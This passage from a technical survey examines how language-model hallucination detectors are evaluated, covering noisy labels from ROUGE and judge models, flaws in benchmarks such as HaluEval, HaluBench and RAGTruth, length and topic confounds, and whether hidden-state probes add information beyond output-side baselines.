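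Retraining the verifier after an update may not restore its old performance either. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examines fine-tuning methods that change only a small number of weights. Logistic regressions trained on the fine-tuned models' hidden states detected hallucinations better in some cases and worse in others. Detectors that used only the models' outputs improved in almost every case.

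## Whether the labels mark real errors

Training or testing a verifier requires labels that show which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a program or another language model label them, and both make mistakes. These mistakes affect both what the verifier learns and how it scores. If a labelling method tends to mark long answers as wrong, a verifier that detects long answers will appear to detect errors, even on held-out answers labelled the same way.

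### How an answer gets its label

The simplest way to label answers is string matching, which counts an answer as correct if it contains an entry from the answer key. This works well when the right answer has only one name, but many keys are incomplete. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers label hallucinations, describes a model that was asked what a topographic map shows and answered "elevation", when the key listed only "relief". Matching can also be too lenient. It counts "1813 or perhaps 1815" as correct if either year is in the key, even if the model is only guessing.

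ROUGE, which researchers developed to assess summaries, measures word overlap instead. The common variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. In another example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model correctly gives a novel's publication date: "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is just "1813", so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3. A wrong answer can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because one of the two words matches.

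A judge model can avoid these mistakes. It is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, then decides whether that answer is right. Its reliability depends heavily on which model is used. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) asked several models whether answers agreed with a supplied document. GPT-4o was right 86.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 58.7%. Judging with a reference answer is easier, but the judge still needs checking.

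Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two people mark the unsupported passages in each of nearly 18,000 responses. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained such a passage, but only 78.8% on the passages themselves. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the source documents did not mention it, even if it was true, so a verifier that detects only falsehoods would score lower on these labels.

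Finally, researchers can start from a correct answer and corrupt it, as Azaria and Mitchell did by swapping values in a table. The label is then almost certainly right, but a verifier can learn to recognise the corruption.

These methods usually give every kind of wrong answer the same label, so they do not separate ignorance from a failure to use knowledge that the model has. Simhi and colleagues had to ask the same question in more than one way to tell the two apart. A probe trained on the merged label will mostly learn the more common kind of error because it sees more examples of it.

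### How a labelling mistake becomes a signal

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are long and the rest short, and 30% of each group are wrong. Length then doesn't predict correctness, so a detector that uses only length has an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose a matcher marks 70 correct long answers as wrong and makes no other errors.

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
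| Really correct | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Labelled wrong | 130 | 240 | 370 |
| Labelled correct | 70 | 560 | 630 |

Long answers now make up 35.1% of the labelled errors but only 11.1% of the answers labelled correct. By the formula for a verifier that responds to a single feature, the length detector scores

AUROC = 1/2 + (0.351 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.62

The detector has not changed and still cannot detect errors. A perfect detector would flag only 300 of the 370 labelled errors, because the other 70 are not errors, so its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.91. Training a probe on these labels would make the problem worse, because the probe would improve its score by using information about length in the hidden states.

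Random mistakes are less harmful. Let α be the share of labelled errors that are really correct, and β the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's scores, both among the really wrong answers and among the really correct ones, then

measured AUROC − 1/2 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 1/2)

If the matcher had mislabelled 70 correct answers at random, α would be 0.19 and β would be 0. The perfect detector would again score 0.91, but the length detector would stay at 0.50, because random labelling mistakes can hide a signal but cannot create one except by chance.

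### What changed when a judge replaced ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much this matters in practice. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The researchers labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and a cut-off of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. Two of the detectors use hidden states without any training on labels. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states of an answer spread over. These are the average AUROCs when the prompt contained no example answers:

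| Detector | Llama: ROUGE | Llama: judge | Mistral: ROUGE | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector in the table for both models. With the judge's labels, it did much worse than semantic entropy, and the scores of the two detectors that use hidden states also dropped sharply. Both detectors correlate closely with length (0.76 to 0.89), so much of their apparent success probably came from the same labelling mistakes.

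The effect was greatest for Mistral, which tended to give wordy answers. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE labeled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct. Most of the answers that ROUGE rejected and the judge accepted were presumably correct answers in full sentences. Adding five example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between the two sets of scores for most detectors, because the models' answers then looked more like the reference answers.

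The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, somewhat exaggerates the change. It is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. That drop is 31% of the original score. The paper's figure comes from dividing the drop by the lower score instead.

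Answer length still predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of about 0.64, and 0.67 to 0.69 with example answers in the prompt. Wrong answers may really be longer, for instance because a model elaborates on its first mistake. The judge may also be biased against long answers, which these scores cannot rule out.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, favouring cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. The published scores fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 correct answers, in which the judge and ROUGE each caught 67 of the wrong ones. The judge also flagged 24 correct answers, and ROUGE flagged 100. The judge was therefore much more accurate, but about a quarter of the answers it flagged as wrong in this difficult sample were correct.

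Other automatic measures do not solve the problem. The researchers tested four alternatives to ROUGE, including BERTScore, which compares meanings using vectors from a language model, and none agreed with the judge consistently better than ROUGE did. The study did not include trained probes, so it does not show how far their scores would have fallen. But a probe trained on ROUGE labels has even more opportunity to exploit length than the detectors in the study, which were not trained on those labels.

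### How three benchmarks were built

Most hallucination benchmarks use a language model to write the wrong answers, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). To build *HaluEval*, one of the most widely used, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background from Wikipedia, and asked for a wrong answer that sounded plausible. ChatGPT produced two and chose the more convincing one. In one pair, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". The benchmark has 10,000 such questions, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 summaries.

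The right answers to HaluEval's questions come from an older dataset, and ChatGPT wrote all the wrong ones, so any difference in style between the two also predicts the label. One such difference is length. The prompt allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. For one question that "New York City" would have answered correctly, ChatGPT wrote a 13-word answer placing two New York skyscrapers in Albany. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

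In a smaller part of HaluEval, people labelled 5,000 responses that ChatGPT wrote to ordinary requests. To find likely hallucinations, Li and colleagues sampled three responses to each request and kept the requests whose responses differed most. This will have removed many self-consistent errors, which are the hardest for verifiers to detect. A successor, HaluEval 2.0, also selects questions that are likely to produce hallucinations, and *HalluLens* (2025) warns that such selection may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use.

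Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench, which has about 15,000 examples, each with a document, a question and an answer. An answer counts as a hallucination if the document does not support it. About 10,000 examples come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four datasets on reading comprehension, finance and medicine. Half of these keep the original answer, and in the other half GPT-4o subtly altered it to make it wrong. One document describes a football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. For the question of which team kicked the longest field goal, the altered answer is "Rams". Only 900 examples, from RAGTruth, contain models' attempts at a correct answer.

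Results from the same paper suggest that altered answers are a poor substitute for natural errors. Ravi and colleagues trained a judge called Lynx, based on Llama 3 70B, on 2,400 examples that included many altered answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86.4% on the reading comprehension questions but fell from 83.8% to 80.2% on RAGTruth. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, so accepting every answer would have scored 82.2%. Adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data raised accuracy on RAGTruth to 85.8%. Lynx reads text rather than hidden states, but the same problem applies to a probe trained on altered answers.

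RAGTruth consists entirely of natural output. Niu and colleagues had six models answer everyday questions using retrieved passages, summarise news and describe businesses from structured data. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. People found hallucinations in 43% of the responses.

Even carefully labelled natural output can contain confounds, such as the type of task. Hallucinations appeared in 69% of the business descriptions but in about 30% of the other responses. Business descriptions make up 55.5% of the responses with hallucinations and 19.2% of those without. A detector that only distinguished business descriptions from other responses would have an AUROC of 0.68 on the whole collection.

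### A comparison of 22 detectors

In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu set out to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from flaws in benchmarks. They evaluated 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They divide the datasets into two groups. In HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical dataset and a legal one, the test supplies the answers, and the prompt contains both the correct and hallucinated versions. They describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as collections of freely generated answers.

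As a control, the researchers used a score that measures how similar the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers is, giving more weight to rare words. The score uses no hidden states. If a detector does not beat it by at least 0.05, they treat the detector's success as probably due to the dataset.

Their own probe reads how the hidden state changes between four layers in the upper part of the model. They call it DRIFT, but it is unrelated to the detectors that Bhatnagar and colleagues published under that name, so the table calls it the inter-layer probe. It also includes a version of SAPLMA that uses logistic regression. Both learn from labelled errors. INSIDE is the method that produces EigenScore, and SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between sampled answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on four of the datasets:

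| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity only | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Inter-layer probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Variation of hidden states | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

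Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on HaluEval and similar datasets are largely meaningless, because comparing the texts works just as well. They find that supervised probes do detect hallucinations on HaluBench, where the inter-layer probe and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, while methods that need no labels stay near chance. They also find that no method works on RAGTruth, where all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57.

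The strongest evidence for the first conclusion is a second test on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and the inter-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Lee and colleagues found an even larger drop on TruthfulQA when they switched from ready-made answers to the model's own. The near-perfect scores of other probes on HaluEval's questions are therefore weak evidence that those probes would catch a model's own mistakes.

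The leak comes only partly from HaluEval, though. The dataset supplies both answers, but whoever runs the test decides whether to put both in the prompt. In their own tests, Li and colleagues showed models one answer at a time, chosen at random from the pair. SAPLMA's score of 0.54 is odd, since the leak should have helped it as much as it helped the inter-layer probe.

### How well the conclusions hold up

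The second conclusion assumes that HaluBench's answers were freely generated, but most weren't. About two thirds of its examples come from HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticise most strongly, and GPT-4o altered about half of the 4,000 answers from the other question-answering datasets. The text-similarity score was 0.77 on HaluBench, compared with about 0.50 on freely generated datasets, according to a diagram in the paper. HaluBench therefore belongs largely with the flawed datasets, and the probes' AUROC of 0.91 may partly reflect how ChatGPT and GPT-4o write wrong answers.

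Two other results support this. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.725 on HaluBench, the best transfer between any two of the six datasets, as we would expect if the two datasets share a source. The best method on HaluBench performed about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set, so the signal it learned may be something simple, such as style.

The control isn't strong enough to settle the question. It measures only shared words, so it can miss differences in tone, sentence structure or detail that a probe could learn from labelled examples. It is also too strong in one respect, because it uses the reference answer, which a deployed verifier would not have. A fairer control would train a classifier on the text of the answers with the same labels as the probe, as Azaria and Mitchell did in their comparison with BERT.

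The poor results of the label-free methods are also doubtful. Many of these methods measure how uncertain a model is about its own answer, so there is little reason to expect them to work on an answer from ChatGPT. They do better when models judge their own answers. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs, averaged over seven datasets, of 0.70 for EigenScore and 0.72 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used. *OpenHalDet* (2026) reports scores of 66 to 76 out of 100 for six label-free methods on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

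The appendix of *PARALLAX* may help to explain the difference. It describes all text generation as greedy, which means that the model always chose the most likely token. If this included the ten samples that INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT compare, the samples would have been identical and neither method could have worked. The main text contradicts this by calling the samples random. But INSIDE scored 0.50 on four of the six datasets, which is the score that identical samples would produce.

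The third conclusion, about RAGTruth, does not match the paper's own results. One method there scored 0.39, and the method that measures the variation of hidden states across samples scored 0.78. That method scored only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to misconceptions that the model holds with confidence, so it may not be reliable. Still, its result contradicts the claim that every method fails. (A later section covers higher scores on RAGTruth from October 2026.)

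RAGTruth also does not test a verifier's usual task, which is to judge answers written by the model whose hidden states it uses. The six models that wrote RAGTruth's responses are not among the twelve in the comparison. Llama 3.3 70B read text from older models, and the probes used the hidden states it computed while reading. The probes' failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the models that wrote the responses had represented their own errors.

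The test sets are also small. Five of the six datasets had about 500 answers, and the researchers set aside 20% of them for testing. For RAGTruth, that gives a test set of about 31 responses with hallucinations and 69 without. A detector that guesses at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in about 95% of such tests, so a score of 0.57 could come from a useless detector or a moderately good one. The published confidence intervals are narrower than 100 test answers would produce, so the researchers may have combined results from several splits. Even with all 500 answers, the 95% range for random guessing would be about 0.45 to 0.55.

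The paper's results support a narrower finding than its conclusions suggest. A detector can succeed on some popular datasets without recognising errors, and scores can fall sharply when the model writes its own answers. The comparison does not establish that supervised probes work where other methods fail, or that hidden states contain no signal on RAGTruth.

### Better labels

A refusal such as "I don't know" needs its own label because it neither answers the question nor misleads anyone. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, although its judge identifies them separately. Deng and colleagues count an explicit refusal as truthful, so only an answer the model commits to can be a hallucination. Their rule suits a verifier better, but it still gives refusals and correct answers the same label.

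Whether refusals count as errors can greatly change a detector's score. With example answers in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, answered about 1,054 correctly and got about 1,864 wrong. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on the real answers and always rates refusals as riskier than any of them. Its AUROC across all the questions would be about 0.78 if refusals count as errors and about 0.42 if they count as correct.

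| How refusals count | AUROC |
|---|---|
| As errors | 0.78 |
| Left out | 0.70 |
| As truthful | 0.42 |

In the first row, refusals make up 27% of the errors, and the detector classifies them all correctly. In the last row, they make up 40% of the truthful responses, and the detector misclassifies them all. Reporting refusals separately avoids both distortions and shows how often the model declines to answer.

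A judge model needs an audit on the data it will label. People should check a random sample of the answers it marks correct as well as those it marks wrong, which gives estimates of β and α. If 10% of its labelled errors are really correct and 5% of the answers it accepts are really wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.80 implies a true value of

1/2 + (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.85

This correction works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's scores. The audit should also check whether the mistakes are more common in long answers, on certain topics or in answers from a certain model. Reporting the AUROC of answer length on the same labels is an easy additional test.

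The answers should come from the generator whose hidden states the verifier reads. This requires more labelling, because each new generator needs its own labelled answers. It also brings back differences in topic and difficulty between right and wrong answers, unless researchers select questions that the generator gets right about half the time, as Servedio and colleagues did.

The existing RAGTruth dataset can also help, because four of the six models that wrote its responses are open. Researchers can run those models' responses back through them and read the original hidden states. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a later addition to the test set, which contains annotated responses from Llama 3 8B.

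## What hidden states add to the question and the visible answer

Even with perfect labels, a verifier can score well without using information found only in the generator's hidden states. Some questions are harder than others, and wrong answers often look different from right ones, so a predictor without hidden states can use both patterns to judge answers. To show that hidden states add information, the verifier must beat a strong predictor that has the question, the answer and the token probabilities, but no hidden states.

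The generator computes its hidden states from the text, so in principle they contain no information that the text lacks. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare this to an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. They therefore measure usable information, meaning how much a particular kind of predictor, such as a logistic regression, can extract. By that measure hidden states can add a great deal, but the amount depends on the predictor, and comparing them with a weak text-only verifier makes them look more valuable than they are.

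### What the subject alone predicts

Suppose a model answers 500 history questions and gets 70% of them wrong, and 500 science questions and gets 30% wrong. A detector gives every history answer a high error score and every science answer a low one. The high scores go to 350 of the 500 errors and 150 of the 500 correct answers, so by the formula for a single feature,

AUROC = 1/2 + (0.70 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.70

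Within history, all answers get the same score, as do all answers within science, so every pair within a subject is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The detector has learned something real about the model, and a company could use it to send history questions elsewhere. But it cannot identify which history answers to distrust, and it doesn't need hidden states. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 on these questions might only be detecting the subject.

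### Predicting errors from the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) estimated how much question-side information contributes to the scores of real probes. They count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Their probe was a small neural network that read Llama 3 8B's hidden state just before the model answered. For comparison, they used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a vector, and trained a classifier on those vectors to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts, but it can easily encode a question's topic and type.

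In the datasets examined, a question's type and topic help predict whether the model will answer it correctly. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that ask for a number. On ParaRel, which contains short factual prompts on 31 topics, the share of correct answers was close to 0% or 100% for many topics. Incomplete answer keys add to the effect. ParaRel lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so "mathematics" counts as an error. A classifier can then do well by treating every question about someone's field of work as a likely failure.

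Seo and colleagues also tested both methods on topics that were absent from the training data. For Mintaka, they removed yes-or-no and numerical questions as well. Explain, the third dataset here, asks for a description of a named subject, such as a book. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Question only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
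| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new topics | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, a probe trained on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89, and an encoder without access to them came within 0.06 of that. Both scores fell sharply on new topics, so recognising topics probably accounted for much of the probe's original score. The probe still did better than the encoder in every test.

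Seo and colleagues treat the difference as the part of the score that reflects the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But the encoder does use some information about the generator, contrary to what they argue, because its classifier learned from Llama's successes and failures, which reveal the topics Llama is weak in. The encoder is also a fairly weak baseline. A stronger model given only the question might recognise how famous a person is, for example, and predict more of Llama's errors without using Llama's hidden states.

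The timing of the prediction also limits the result. The probe read the hidden state before the answer so that it could not simply judge the text. But Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best at the tokens that state the answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about whether a model can anticipate its errors than about how well a verifier can judge a finished answer.

### Adding is better than subtracting

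Subtracting one AUROC from another is a poor way to measure what hidden states contribute. To see why, return to the history and science questions and suppose that some internal signal separates errors from correct answers equally well in both subjects, with an AUROC of 0.70. If its scores for errors and for correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible detectors would score as follows:

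| What the detector uses | Both subjects together | Within one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Internal signal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Subject and internal signal | 0.79 | 0.70 |

On the mixed questions, the subject and the internal signal have the same AUROC, so subtracting one from the other gives zero, as if the signal added nothing. Yet using both raises the score to 0.79. The difference also depends on the mix of questions. A probe that picks up both cues beats the subject alone by 0.09 on mixed questions but by 0.20 within one subject, even though the signal itself is unchanged. This may partly explain why the difference on ParaRel doubled when Seo and colleagues separated the topics.

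Hewitt and colleagues propose a better comparison. They train one predictor on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline information together with the hidden states:

gain = score(baseline + hidden states) − score(baseline)

The hidden states are no longer penalized for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. This gain is the incremental value of the hidden states. Its size still depends on the questions, as the example shows, but it will be positive whenever the second predictor makes good use of new information. Hewitt and colleagues developed the method to study grammar, where subtraction had made later layers of some models seem to contain less information about parts of speech than they did, because those layers had mostly lost information that the word itself already revealed.

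### Question predictors on unfamiliar data

A predictor can also fail because it has learned patterns that do not carry over to new data. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger text encoder than Seo and colleagues did, an OpenAI model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers. They trained classifiers on these vectors to predict which questions six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, would answer correctly. Their hidden-state method read a model's hidden state at the end of each question, along the direction given by the difference between the mean state for questions the model got right and the mean state for questions it got wrong.

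The hidden-state direction and a logistic regression on the text vectors were both trained on TriviaQA. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the logistic regression did slightly better. On new datasets, the hidden-state direction beat every other method, including the models' own stated confidence. Its lead over the next best method was 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in, 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic medals. The lead was larger on simple arithmetic, but no method worked well on GSM8K's school maths problems.

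This is good evidence that hidden states contain information that a general-purpose text vector does not provide in a form that transfers, but it is less clear what that information is. Questions about cities differ only in the city's name, so only the name can distinguish an easy question from a hard one. The hidden states may mostly reflect how familiar the model is with that name. Cheang and colleagues found that Wikipedia page views alone can predict many errors about obscure people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not give their text classifiers a similar measure, such as a city's population.

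Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made the comparison on mathematics and programming. Their rivals were the length of the question and a word-count classifier, which gives each word a weight and more credit to rare words. All the predictors worked before the model had written anything. The mathematics scores are averages over three datasets, and each row counts success differently, as one attempt, a majority vote of five or at least one success in five:

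| Generator and task | Probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths, one attempt | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, one attempt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low effort, vote of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high effort, vote of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code, any of five | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
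| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code, any of five | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe leads clearly in most of the mathematics comparisons, but for one model, question length is a better predictor. On code, the probe's AUROC of 0.91 is less impressive given that the word-count classifier scores 0.86, and for the DeepSeek model word counts do slightly better than the probe. GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate when it reasoned for longer, but its probe's score fell. That makes sense if the outcome depends increasingly on reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

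A question's difficulty for people is another kind of information about the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than these ratings did at every level of reasoning effort, so they were not just detecting what people find hard. The ratings were at a disadvantage because nobody had fitted them to the model's results. The word-count classifier was trained on those results, but it also did worse than the linear probe on these problems.

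Text classifiers do worst when the task requires factual knowledge. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, and compared them with classifiers that see only short sequences of letters and words. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the text classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success there is little evidence that hidden states add anything to the text. But when trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifiers' accuracy fell to 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the probes.

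Letter sequences do not indicate whether a Spanish word means "cat", so Garg's result shows that the hidden states contain factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about error detection, because a model that represents the correct translation will usually give it when asked, and a verifier most needs to catch the statements the model gets wrong.

### Five kinds of output-side information

A verifier judges an existing answer, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that also uses the answer. Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the model's output can be useful for this. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On new topics, this average had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka, slightly better than the probe's 0.70 and 0.73. It did worse than the probe on Explain, where one word is a poor summary of the answer.

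Li and colleagues, whose cybersecurity probe was described earlier, made the most thorough comparison. Alongside their multiple-choice questions, they used a recall task in which the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its identifier in a public catalogue. A response counts as an error if it contains a nonexistent identifier that was not copied from the prompt. A real identifier that does not fit the description counts as correct, so the task tests only for invented identifiers.

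They sorted the information available without hidden states into five groups:

| Information | Identifier recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the answer | Identifiers in the response | Letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Lengths of the options, shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Scores of the four letters, agreement between samples |
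| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

For each group, they trained a separate logistic regression that produces one error score. A second logistic regression then combined the five scores. To measure what hidden states add, they retrained the second stage with a sixth score from a probe. The data splits and the first five scores stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the probe. They always trained the second stage on scores for answers that the first-stage classifiers had not seen in training, because a classifier that had memorised its training data would otherwise have looked more reliable than it was.

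Giving each group a single score also prevents the hidden states from outweighing the output simply because they contain more numbers. A hidden state has thousands of numbers and an output measure such as length has one, so a classifier that takes them all together can easily give the output almost no weight. An early version of the combined predictor in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) had this problem when it compressed all the features at once. The output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, and the predictor scored the same as the hidden states alone.

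These are Li and colleagues' AUROCs:

| Generator and task | Output side | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states add something in all four cases, with gains statistically distinguishable from zero. On the recall task, the probe alone does worse than the output side, so subtracting one score from the other would have suggested that hidden states add nothing.

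### When there is little left to gain

The probe is most accurate on the recall task, but it also adds least there. With a baseline of 0.9889, even a perfect detector could add only 0.0111. On recall, the baseline for Qwen puts 1.11% of pairs of an error and a correct response in the wrong order. Adding hidden states lowers this to 0.95%, which removes about 14% of the ranking mistakes. The reduction is also 14% for Llama on recall, and on multiple choice it is 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Measured by the share of ranking mistakes removed, the gains on the two tasks are much closer than the absolute gains of 0.0016 and 0.0289. Garg similarly recommends dividing a probe's improvement over a simple baseline by the largest improvement possible.

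A probe that adds little to an output-side predictor can still be accurate. If both catch the same errors, either would work well alone, and the choice depends on compute and access to the model. Li and colleagues' generation signals require several extra answers to each question, which a probe does not. When generating those answers takes too much compute, the relevant comparison is between the probe and the output-side signals that don't need them.

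The near-perfect baseline on the recall task also has a mundane explanation, which is that the same identifiers appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can memorise which ones are invented. For Qwen, the identifiers in a response alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. In practice, a program could look up each identifier in the catalogue and make no mistakes.

Li and colleagues therefore split Qwen's identifiers into five sets and tested on each set after training on the others. The output-side score fell to 0.809 and the probe's to 0.832. Combining them gave 0.838, a gain of 0.029 over the output-side score alone, about the same as on the multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate task because it changes which identifiers determine the label. But the result suggests that the gain in the main test was tiny more because identifiers were repeated than because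 the hidden states had little to add.

### How the baseline changes the result

The multiple-choice results show that a weak baseline can easily make hidden states look more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals, Qwen's output-side score fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the apparent gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's AUROC dropped from 0.849 to 0.825. A paper that compared its probe only with the text of the questions and answers could report the larger gain in good faith.

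The gain from hidden states shrank when the baseline included more of the model's text. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama explained its choices, with a median response of 886 characters. The main baseline included only the option Llama chose. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose from 0.747 to 0.769 and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Their text classifiers only count words and short sequences of letters, so a language model that can interpret the explanation might reduce the gain further.

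The combined baseline was not the strongest possible either. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation signals alone reached 0.826, slightly more than all five groups together, because the second stage did not weight the groups perfectly. Against that better baseline, the gain is 0.023 rather than 0.029. Replacing the logistic regression on the hidden states with a small neural network cut the gain to 0.0045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gain is therefore specific to the predictors and dataset used. Both models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the questions concerned cybersecurity.

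### Reading an unfinished answer

Generation signals and the complete text are available only at the end. Kirin tested whether hidden states have an advantage earlier, while a model is still reasoning. The generator was Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each synthetic logic problem, it had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Proof depth, the number of rules the model must apply in sequence, controls the difficulty.

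Models often state a conclusion well before the line marked as the final answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to that line, and 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then. For the new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already given an answer. The probe averaged the hidden states over the prompt and those tokens. Other predictors used the same text, the model's token probabilities or simple facts about the problem. The main test covered 412 held-out responses, 45 of them wrong:

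| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.552 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
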